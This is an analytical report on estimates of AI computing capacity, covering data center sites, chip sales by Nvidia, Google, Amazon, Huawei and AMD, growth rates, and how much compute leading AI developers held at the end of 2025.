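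New Carlisle is hard to assess from satellite images because Amazon cools it with outside air, so there are no large external cooling units to count. Epoch AI relies instead on permits, chip efficiency and reports from others. It had estimated 300,000 H100e for the first seven buildings, or about 457,000 Trainium2 chips. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 were running in Indiana, 9% more than Epoch AI's estimate.

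Some of the site's current totals are projections whose dates have passed. On October 2, Epoch AI's page for Prometheus already listed 770,000 H100e for November 30, based on documents that gave expected completion dates for the power plants. On November 30, the update log recorded the same figure as construction progress. That entry alone doesn't show whether anyone had seen the tents running.

### The seven-month doubling

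Epoch AI's seven-month doubling time, or growth of 3.3 times a year, comes from an exponential trend fitted to the observed records in its June list. The fit uses only about ten points, and the revisions to Prometheus change them. Replacing the two Prometheus entries with the June figure for Colossus 2 raises the fitted rate to about 3.7 times a year (a doubling every 6.4 months), which is well inside Epoch AI's range of 2.3 to 5.1.

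Extending the June trend to late November 2026 gives 1.4 million H100e, close to the revised estimate of 1,475,000 for Colossus 2. In June, Epoch AI expected the record to fall behind the trend for about a year, because it knew of no site that would be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa (3.5 million H100e in November 2027) and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana (3.7 million in January 2028) to bring growth back towards the trend. It has since raised its projection for Hyperion to 5.2 million, though the site had no AI chips running at the time of the June forecast.

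The record for power has grown more slowly than the record for computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months since mid-2024, or growth of 2.3 times a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity by 2.3 suggests that record sites have gained about 40% a year in computing capacity per watt, in line with the improvement in chips.

Ranking sites by power instead of computing capacity can also change which one comes first. In early November, before the revision to Colossus 2, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. But Colossus 2 had 36% more computing capacity, because its Nvidia chips provide about 1.2 H100e per kilowatt of IT power and New Carlisle's Trainium2 chips only 0.8.

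### Horinger and less familiar chips

Estimating computing capacity from power is harder in China, where owners disclose less and many sites use Huawei's Ascend chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the capacity of one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia.

Huawei's campus there has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The north zone's buildings have few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye excluded them as unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones together have four buildings that appear complete, with cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. One image showed water vapour above a tower, and another showed coloured ghosts around some of the fans. A satellite camera can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan appears in several places. These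 signs suggested that three of the four buildings were running.

Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips the buildings held from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for installation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also applies the reported occupancy rate for server racks in the surrounding district, about 76%, which lowers the power estimate for the four buildings from 286 to about 217 megawatts. The three running buildings would hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100e, which gives the three buildings a total of 81,000 H100e.

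That was 7% of the estimate for Colossus 2 when Cottier and Bye published their study on November 12, and 5.5% after the revision two weeks later. Horinger had 14% of Colossus 2's IT power, so each megawatt at Horinger provided about two-fifths as much computing capacity as one at Colossus 2.

The 90% range for Horinger is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, because the chip type, occupancy and speed per chip are all uncertain. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of the revised estimate for Colossus 2, so the large gap between the two sites is much more certain than the exact percentage.

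The estimated computing capacity of Huawei's site at Wuhu, in eastern China, depends heavily on which chips it is assumed to contain. On November 6 Epoch AI cut its estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. It had previously assumed about 101,000 Ascend 910Cs, but now assumes only 23,000, along with two other types of Ascend chip and about 84,000 of Nvidia's H20s. The estimated number of chips rose by more than 70%, though the estimated computing capacity fell by 45%. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e but generates text at much more than 15% of an H100's speed, so the lower estimate probably understates how useful the site is for serving users.

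The same problem affects forecasts for American sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that the campus's power capacity will grow from 237 to 395 megawatts by late 2028, while its computing capacity will grow from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. Unless Google replaces its older chips, each new megawatt would have to provide more than five times as much computing capacity as each existing one. Most of the projected growth in computing capacity comes from an assumption about which chips Google will install.

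### Installed chips, running chips and their users

Buildings that look finished can stay idle for months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a review of OpenAI's American sites with an image of Abilene from March 24, 2026, put Abilene's current capacity at 0.6 gigawatts and half a million H100e. A later post by Oracle, which owns the hardware, implied that only 200 megawatts were operating on April 22. Epoch AI then went back to counting only the first two buildings, about 250,000 H100e (*Changelog*, 2026).

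Epoch AI also corrected an error in its estimate for Prometheus that satellite images would not have revealed. An industry expert told its staff that five buildings did not hold the 129,000 H100s they had assumed, and that one of the tents was not for AI. Excluding them lowered the site's projected final capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimates that running sites use 60% to 80% of their power capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance. Its H100e figures describe peak computing capacity, so they don't fall when chips are idle.

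A site's capacity is also a poor guide to how much of it goes to training. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of Colossus 1, the leading cluster of March 2025, which had more than 220,000 GPUs (Quartz, 2026). Converge Digest's *SpaceXAI taps Colossus 1 for Anthropic* says that Anthropic planned to use it to expand capacity for its paid subscriptions, Claude Pro and Claude Max. At least part of a cluster built for training would therefore be answering users' requests.

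SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with at least three other companies, Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection, and can train a model on the whole site only if they give up their share. Cursor, which makes programming software, used the site for reinforcement learning on its Composer model, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. Wccftech's *SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 over its mish mash of GPUs* reports that SpaceX agreed to rent GB300s at Colossus 2 to Reflection, another AI company, from July for $150 million a month.

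### Training across several sites

Developers can also train a single model across several sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. The sites then exchange their gradients so that every copy receives the same update. For a model with a trillion parameters and 16-bit gradients, each site sends about 2 terabytes, which takes 1.6 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. The sites lose little time if their chips can keep calculating during the exchange. With slower links, they can exchange updates less often, though this may reduce the quality of the training.

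Epoch AI wrote in June that developers rarely joined several campuses into one training cluster and had demonstrated this only below the largest scale. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that OpenAI and Google had trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, unless those clusters were close together or the runs were too small to count as largest-scale.

Analysts name different clusters as the largest because they define a cluster differently. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, September 2025) called Colossus 1 the largest fully operational "single-coherent cluster", but excluded Google because it trains across several data centers. By Epoch AI's count, New Carlisle had been the largest site since June. Analysts also disagree about power. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first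 site to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Even the boundary of a single project can be unclear. Meta connects Prometheus to nearby data centers rented from other companies and treats them all as one training cluster, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. Epoch AI includes some rented buildings in its total for the site, so its estimate depends on which ones it has identified.

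New Carlisle is part of Amazon's Project Rainier, which spans three states. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was running on a million of the project's Trainium2 chips in October 2025. Those chips are equivalent to about 660,000 H100s, more than twice the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for New Carlisle at the time. No single site reached that capacity until March 2026. If Anthropic could have trained one model on the whole project, Rainier would have been the largest cluster of late 2025, but it would not have appeared in any ranking of individual sites.

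## Chip sales and shipments: estimating the world total

Chipmakers' accounts include chips at sites that satellite surveys have missed, because a chip brings in revenue wherever it ends up. Epoch AI's sales database relies mainly on these accounts (You, Somala and Edelman, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). According to Epoch AI, chipmakers have sold about 20 million H100e in total, more than half of them in 2025.

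No chipmaker publishes a full count of its sales, so the total combines estimates from several methods that vary widely in quality. Where Epoch AI gives 90% intervals, the upper bound is usually about twice the lower bound. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia reports its revenue from data center computing products every quarter, separately from networking equipment. It came to $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next and $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025. Epoch AI converts this revenue into chips and then into computing capacity:

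number of chips = compute revenue × share from that chip / average price

computing capacity = number of chips × H100e per chip

The shares come mostly from what Nvidia's executives tell investors. A rough calculation for fiscal 2025 starts with about $100 billion in hardware revenue, after subtracting the few percent of compute revenue that came from software and cloud services. Blackwell chips brought in about $11 billion, all in the last quarter, and the H20, the version for China, brought in about 13% of the total. The remaining $76 billion came from the H100 and H200. At an average of $28,200 each, that is 2.7 million chips. The full model gives 2.67 million for calendar 2024, which is almost the same period.

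Prices are harder to establish, because Nvidia doesn't publish a price list and large customers negotiate discounts. SemiAnalysis puts a rack of 72 GB200s at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip. The bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Nvidia's compute revenue per chip is lower than the rack price per chip, because part of that price counts as networking revenue and other companies often assemble the servers. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300.

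The B300s that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 show how the price range affects the result. Epoch AI's sales table implies that they earned about $23.3 billion:

$23.3 billion / $43,000 ≈ 541,000 chips

541,000 × 2.53 ≈ 1.37 million H100e

At $38,000 each, the same revenue would mean about 610,000 chips, and at $49,000 about 475,000. The published 90% interval is 461,000 to 638,000 chips (1.16 to 1.61 million H100e), so most of the uncertainty comes from the price. This error doesn't average out over several quarters, because a wrong price affects every quarter in which Nvidia sold the chip. A wrong price has much less effect on the growth rate.

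The model can also put sales in the wrong quarter. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end a month after calendar quarters, and Epoch AI converts between them by assuming steady sales within each fiscal quarter. When sales are rising, this assumption dates some of them slightly too early.

### The check against Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Jensen Huang gave totals for the two latest generations, excluding China. He put Blackwell at 6 million dies, or 3 million chips. The table compares his totals with the model's, and its last row counts each Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100e.

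| Shipped through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell chips | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Both generations | 6.8 million | 7 million |
| Computing capacity | 10.7 million H100e | 11.6 million H100e |

The model comes within 3% of Huang's total chip count but has 15% fewer Blackwells. Rounding can't explain this gap, because 2.54 million chips would be about 5 million dies, not 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or overestimated Blackwell prices. The model also prices every Blackwell chip as part of a GB200 or GB300 system. If many customers bought the cheaper versions, Nvidia would have shipped more chips for the same revenue, but the cheaper chips are slower. If all 3 million Blackwells were the HGX version, at 2.27 H100e each, Huang's figures would give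 a total of 10.8 million H100e, almost the same as the model's. That is an extreme case, since most Blackwells appear to go into the faster rack systems.

The agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI in effect adjusted its model to fit Huang's figure of 4 million chips. Huang also said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from those chips, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's split of Nvidia's revenue gives Hopper about $126 billion, which at $25,000 each would mean 5 million chips. Epoch AI gets a lower count by assuming an average price closer to $30,000. In January 2026 it found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so its staff raised their price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

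Outside analysts' estimates of H20 shipments provide another check. Reuters reported in February 2025 that analysts estimated Nvidia had shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's table add up to 963,000. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI used the same Reuters report to help set the H20's price.

### Google's TPUs

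Google doesn't say how many TPUs it buys, and it sold none directly to other companies in the period the original model covers. Epoch AI therefore starts from the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives said that custom AI chips made up 65% to 70% of its AI chip revenue. That comes to $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The other main customer, Meta, reported spending about $1 billion with Broadcom, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for TPUs.

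The next step is to estimate what Google pays for each chip. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

A seventh-generation TPU costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make. If it costs $5,000, the price would be $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60%, and about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch AI's median price estimate is $12,000, in line with two outside reports, but one semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. The same spending would buy 50% more chips at $8,000 than at $12,000.

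The hardest part is working out which TPU generations Google bought each quarter. A sixth-generation v6e costs Google about 50% more than the older v5e but has more than four times its computing capacity. The mix can't be determined from Broadcom's accounts, so Epoch AI estimates it largely from conversations with experts. In January 2026 it concluded that Google had switched to new generations faster than it had assumed. The revision raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing capacity by 36%, but raised the number of chips by only 5% and their cost by 3%.

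Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs (2 million H100e) in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter and with twice the total computing capacity. Broadcom's revenue supports a number in this range. According to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*, the company earned $16.7 billion from AI semiconductors in its third fiscal quarter and expected $21.7 billion in its fourth, both of which overlap with the third calendar quarter. If custom chips still made up 65% to 70% of this revenue, Google bought 78% of them (HSBC's forecast for the year) and each TPU cost $12,000, Broadcom would have shipped between 700,000 and 1 million TPUs.

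The average of 2.5 H100e per chip is slightly higher than the seventh generation's 2.3, which suggests that the quarter included some newer chips. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the TPU 8i. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's January table lists about 780,000 TPUs with a capacity of 0.8 million H100e. Over the following year, computing capacity grew 2.5-fold while the number of chips barely increased.

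### Amazon, Huawei and the smaller makers

Epoch AI first estimated the total number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from data centers. It estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle and Madison County sites held about 1 million of the chips at the end of 2025, then estimated what share of all Trainium2s this was, which gave a total of about 2.5 million. In a note in the January sales table, Epoch AI's staff wrote that they were relatively confident the total was more than 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure in March.

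The original estimate was 1.8 times too high, although the count for the two sites may have been about right. The error came from guessing how many chips were elsewhere. A later version of the same calculation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% range of 1.3 to 2.7 million, so Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range. The correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4% of the world total.

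Counts of Amazon's older chips differ even more, but they matter less to the world total. The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Epoch AI attributes about 300,000 of that year's chips to Trainium2 and estimates that there were between 200,000 and 1 million older models. An older chip has only about 0.2 H100e, so the difference between the low and high estimates is about 160,000 H100e.

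For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' counts. They roughly agree on 400,000 to 450,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, except for the Financial Times, which reported 200,000. For 2025 they disagree much more:

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | n/a | About 300,000 |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 Ascends in total | |
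| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 |

For Huawei, Epoch AI mainly follows SemiAnalysis, whose estimate is the most detailed, and gets 530,000 H100e with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. That interval is too narrow, since Bernstein's numbers would give about 390,000 and the Commerce Department's at most about 150,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would leave out those Huawei made with imported silicon or memory. Epoch AI calls its Huawei intervals "relatively unprincipled" in the sales table.

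Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is easier to count because its annual report gives total unit sales, which were 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for other devices, which leaves roughly 110,000 AI accelerators, or about 29,000 H100e. AMD's reported data center revenue combines AI chips with ordinary processors. The firmest figure for its AI chips alone is the company's statement that their revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024.

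The next table shows the five largest makers' estimated sales in the third quarter of 2025. Amazon's figure is half of the revised estimate for the second half of the year.

| Maker | Main evidence | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Compute revenue and estimated prices | 1,030,000 | 2.37 million | 64% |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and production costs | 780,000 | 0.80 million | 21% |
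| Amazon | Company statement of a cumulative total | 325,000 | 0.21 million | 6% |
| AMD | Data center revenue and estimated prices | 114,000 | 0.20 million | 5% |
| Huawei | Analysts' counts | 200,000 | 0.13 million | 4% |

Nvidia made about two fifths of these chips, but they account for nearly two thirds of the computing capacity. The least reliable estimates, those for Amazon and Huawei, cover a tenth of the world total. Even if both were twice the true values, correcting them would lower the total by only 5%.

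Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi, startups such as Cerebras and Groq, and consumer graphics cards. It thinks the missing AI chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's stock. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

### Three headline growth rates

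Epoch AI has published three different headline growth rates since early 2025. They use different data and don't all measure the same quantity.

| Published | What it measures | Makers | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Stock in operation | Nvidia | Since 2019 | 2.3 (2.2–2.5) |
| January 2026 | Additions each quarter | Five makers | Since 2022 | 3.3 (2.7–4.1) |
| October 2026 | Additions each quarter | Makers in the sales database | 2023 | About 6 |
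| October 2026 | Additions each quarter | Makers in the sales database | Since 2024 | About 2.5 |

The February 2025 estimate came before the sales database. Epoch AI scaled up the mix of Nvidia chips in its dataset of publicly reported clusters to match Nvidia's revenue. The known clusters accounted for only about 20% of the spending, so Epoch AI assumed that the other 80% went to the same mix. The resulting estimate was a stock of 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 4 million H100e.

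The later sales model gives nearly the same total for Nvidia chips sold from 2022 to 2024, about 4.2 million H100e without Blackwell. The match is partly luck, because the two estimates count different mixes of chips. The older method added the equivalent of about 2.1 million A100s to the stock in 2022 and the first half of 2023, while the sales table has only about 1 million A100s and A800s (the version for China) since the start of 2022.

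In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that "total available computing capacity" was growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. However, according to its explanation of the method, it fitted the trend to the amount sold each quarter, so the seven-month doubling time applies to quarterly sales rather than to the total. The sales table starts in 2022 for Nvidia and Google and in 2024 for the other three makers. Epoch AI argues that the missing earlier data hardly matter because those three made less than 10% of chips in early 2024, but they account for 25% of that quarter's computing capacity in its table.

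The growth rate depends on how the fit handles these gaps. A line fitted to the table's 14 complete quarters gives 3.9 times a year. Including the incomplete quarters at either end lowers this to 3.4, close to the published rate. Counting only Nvidia and Google over the complete quarters gives 3.6. All three rates are within Epoch AI's interval.

A single growth rate for the period since 2022 also hides a slowdown. In an October 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia was expanding production of the H100, and by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further during the period since 2024, but that change can't be distinguished from chance in the data. It could also reflect a lull before Rubin, since the analysis ended before Nvidia had booked any Rubin sales.

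The next table adds up the quarterly estimates for each year. It uses the January sales data with the later correction for Trainium2, and the total of 20.2 million H100e for the end of 2025.

| Year | Sold in the year (million H100e) | Growth in sales | Total sold since 2022 (million H100e) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | n/a | 0.28 | n/a |
| 2023 | 1.29 | 4.6 | 1.57 | 5.6 |
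| 2024 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 20.2 | 3.0 |

The total stock grew threefold in 2025, although sales grew only 2.6-fold, because the stock was still small compared with a year's sales. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, growth in the stock will gradually fall to that rate. The early figures overstate growth. The 5.6-fold figure for 2023 leaves out chips from before 2022, and including the roughly 0.33 million H100e of Nvidia chips already in operation would lower it to about 3. Part of the growth in 2024 comes from the three makers that first appear in the table that year.

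### Spending and better chips

Epoch AI has also calculated how much buyers spent on AI chips in each quarter, in 2025 dollars. Spending rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the fourth. Performance per dollar hardly changed over that period, so nearly all of the 2023 growth in computing power sold came from buyers spending more.

Growth since then has come from both higher spending and better performance per dollar. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, spending rose from $22 billion to $60 billion, or about 1.8 times a year. Computing capacity grew 2.5 times a year, which implies that performance per dollar rose about 1.4 times a year. Most of that improvement came when buyers moved to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar on average than chips bought in 2024, compared with a 23% gain the year before.

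These figures are based on what each owner paid for its chips. Google and Amazon buy from manufacturing partners with lower margins than Nvidia's, so they get more performance per dollar. If they gained market share, average performance per dollar would rise even if the chips didn't improve.

### The latest total and the AI 2027 forecast

Epoch AI's January 2026 total was more than 15 million H100e. Those chips had a combined rated power of more than 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. The newer total of about 20 million also covers the rest of 2025 and reflects several revisions, so the difference between the two totals doesn't measure growth over a few months.

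No comparable total is available for late 2026, but the growth rate allows a rough projection. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times those of 2025, chipmakers will sell another 34 million H100e, bringing the total to about 54 million by the end of the year. The total would be 47 million if sales doubled and 61 million if they tripled.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, came with a forecast of the world's AI computing capacity. It projected growth from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. Epoch AI's later data give a similar starting point of about 9.3 million H100e for chips sold through March 2025.

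The forecast has so far been slightly too low. At the growth rate it predicted, the stock would have reached 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 10% less than Epoch AI's estimate. It would reach 41 million at the end of 2026, well below the projected 54 million. The comparison will become harder as Rubin spreads, because a Rubin chip counts as more than twice as many H100e when measured in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

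### The delay between sale and operation

The totals in Epoch AI's sales database include chips that are not yet running, and there are many of these when sales are growing quickly. Makers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If every chip took three months to start running, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e would have been running at the end of the year, or about 12 million if it took six months.

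In its February 2025 study, Epoch AI assumed a delay of three months and also tested delays of one and six months. Across these delays, the estimated stock ranged from 3 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but estimated growth stayed at 2.3 to 2.4 times a year.

A delay that gets longer does reduce growth. With a three-month delay throughout, the stock in operation would have grown about 3.3-fold during 2025. If a shortage of power or buildings had lengthened the delay from three months to six during the year, the stock would have grown only about 2.5-fold on the same sales, and sales data alone would not have revealed the slowdown.

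### Retired chips

The sales database doesn't subtract chips that have failed or that owners have switched off. This has little effect so far because most of the stock is new. Even if owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022 and 2023, the total at the end of 2025 would be only 8% lower.

The February 2025 study allowed for failures by assuming an average chip life of five years. Epoch AI chose this as a midpoint between two very different failure rates. One study followed 18,688 Nvidia GPUs in a supercomputer for six years and found one failure per GPU every 2.9 years. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures on 16,384 H100s in 54 days, or about one per GPU every nine years. Chips can survive many of these failures, so they may last longer than either figure suggests. Raising the assumed life from three years to nine increased the estimated stock from 3 × 10^21 to 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s and left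 growth at 2.3 times a year.

Retirement will matter more if sales stop growing. With constant sales and a five-year life, the number of chips in use would stop growing after five years, because owners would retire as many chips as they bought. The total in a database that only adds up sales would keep rising.

### Customs records as a cross-check

Customs records show where chips go, which is rarely disclosed in company accounts. Epoch AI relied mainly on these records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

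Through 2025, Huawei sold about 0.71 million H100e, Cambricon about 0.04 million, and Nvidia about 0.38 million in chips designed for the Chinese market. Based on these sales, China's share of the world total is 5.6%. Epoch AI found a similar share, just over 5%, when it estimated who owned the chips, as expected, since both estimates rely on the same sales data.

The customs-based share is nearly twice as high. Part of the difference may arise because the estimates cover different dates, since the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China in 2026. Chips that reached China through other countries could explain another part. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates with a separate model based mainly on public indictments and press reports. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is somewhat higher than those of the think tank CNAS and the newsletter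 ChinaTalk, though the ranges overlap.

Trade statistics also don't count chips as chips when they arrive inside other products. AEI, a Washington think tank, calculated that the United States reported importing only $40 billion of chips of all kinds in 2023, about 3% of world chip imports. Together with domestic production, those imports accounted for only about half of the chips the country used. Many of the rest probably entered inside finished goods. AI chips usually cross borders inside servers, so counting only the customs category for chips would greatly underestimate the American share. Adding servers brings in machines without AI chips, so an analyst then has to estimate how much of the servers' value to count. Federal Reserve staff use a broader category of "AI-related goods" to track world imports each month.

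Customs records give the value of goods, and converting that value into a number of chips requires the same uncertain prices as converting Nvidia's revenue does. The records are therefore better for checking how the world total divides among countries than for checking the total itself. Manufacturing data can check the total without relying on prices. Epoch AI estimates the share of the world's advanced chip, memory and packaging capacity that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. A finished AI chip needs all three, so their supply sets an upper limit on sales, but manufacturing happens months before the finished chip reaches a customer.

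## How much of the world's AI compute goes to training

Only a small part of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 was training new models. Some chips had not yet been installed. Many others ran recommendation systems, cloud customers' software and other work outside the leading AI laboratories. The laboratories used a large part of their capacity to answer users' requests, and most of their research capacity for experiments.

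The table puts a rough number on each step. A final training run is the one that produces the released version of a model.

| Stage | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Share of chips sold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 | 100% | Mostly chipmakers' accounts |
| Running | 12–16 | 60–80% | Assumed delay of three to six months |
| Used by five leading developers | 6.1 | 30% | Power figures, filings and estimates |
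| Used for their research and training | About 3 | 15% | OpenAI's even split in 2025, applied to all five |
| Used for their final training runs | About 0.3 | 1.5% | A tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024 |

The last two rows are only illustrations, because they apply OpenAI's proportions to companies that may have different ones. They also leave out everyone else who trains models, such as smaller laboratories and the teams behind Meta's recommendation systems.

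### From OpenAI's power to its computing capacity

OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that the data centers it used had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and that it expected 1.9 at the end of 2025. No other leading laboratory has published such a series, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI converts this power into computing capacity using the same kind of overheads it applies to single sites. The table lists the power each chip needs and the computing capacity a megawatt can support.

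| Chip | Server power per chip | With other equipment | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 watts | 926 watts | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 watts | 1,454 watts | 688 |
| GB200 | 1,833 watts | 2,090 watts | 1,211 |
| GB300 | 1,944 watts | 2,216 watts | 1,142 |

OpenAI has not said which chips it uses. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales outside China, after allowing for the delay between sale and operation. It divides the added power according to how much each type of chip would draw. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s needing 1,500 watts each and A100s needing 1,000, then 100 new megawatts would consist of 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s. That is 40,000 chips of each type, equivalent to about 53,000 H100s. Epoch AI keeps chips from earlier years in the total because OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on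 long contracts.

| End of year | Power | H100e | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917 |

Power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while computing capacity grew 17-fold because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The capacity added in 2025 averaged about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, which implies that roughly two thirds of the new power went to Blackwell chips and the rest to H100s and H200s.

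OpenAI's rounding makes the early growth uncertain. A figure of 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so power may have grown by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3 in 2024. For 2025, the main uncertainty is whether the figures cover only IT power or whole facilities, including cooling. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that they are for IT power. If they cover whole facilities, the power available to the computers was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.

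OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, which provides a separate check on the estimates from power. Using typical rental prices, Epoch AI converts this spending into 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, 6% below the estimate from power, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about 30% above it. Capacity grew 3.2-fold in 2025 according to the spending estimates, compared with 4.5-fold according to the power estimates. The size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 is therefore better established than its growth during that year.

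### Estimates for five developers

The next table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI and four other developers. They cover research, training and serving.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
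| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Filings and satellite images |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute. SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all of its chips were at the two Colossus sites, which SpaceX described in its filings. Epoch AI's documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher figure of 635,000 (587,000 to 787,000), which allows for a one-in-three chance that part of Colossus 2's second cluster was already running.

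The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are the widest because neither parent company reports how much computing capacity its laboratory gets. For Google, Epoch AI starts with 4.98 million H100e owned and assumes that 69% of it was running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. Part of that half still serves DeepMind's work, because Google Cloud also runs the Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind:

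0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 35% and 57% figures are largely guesswork, and the combined share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with an even split between cloud and other uses, which would leave only 10% for DeepMind's consumer products and Google's own recommendation systems. Google also didn't specify whether the split was of power, money or computing speed.

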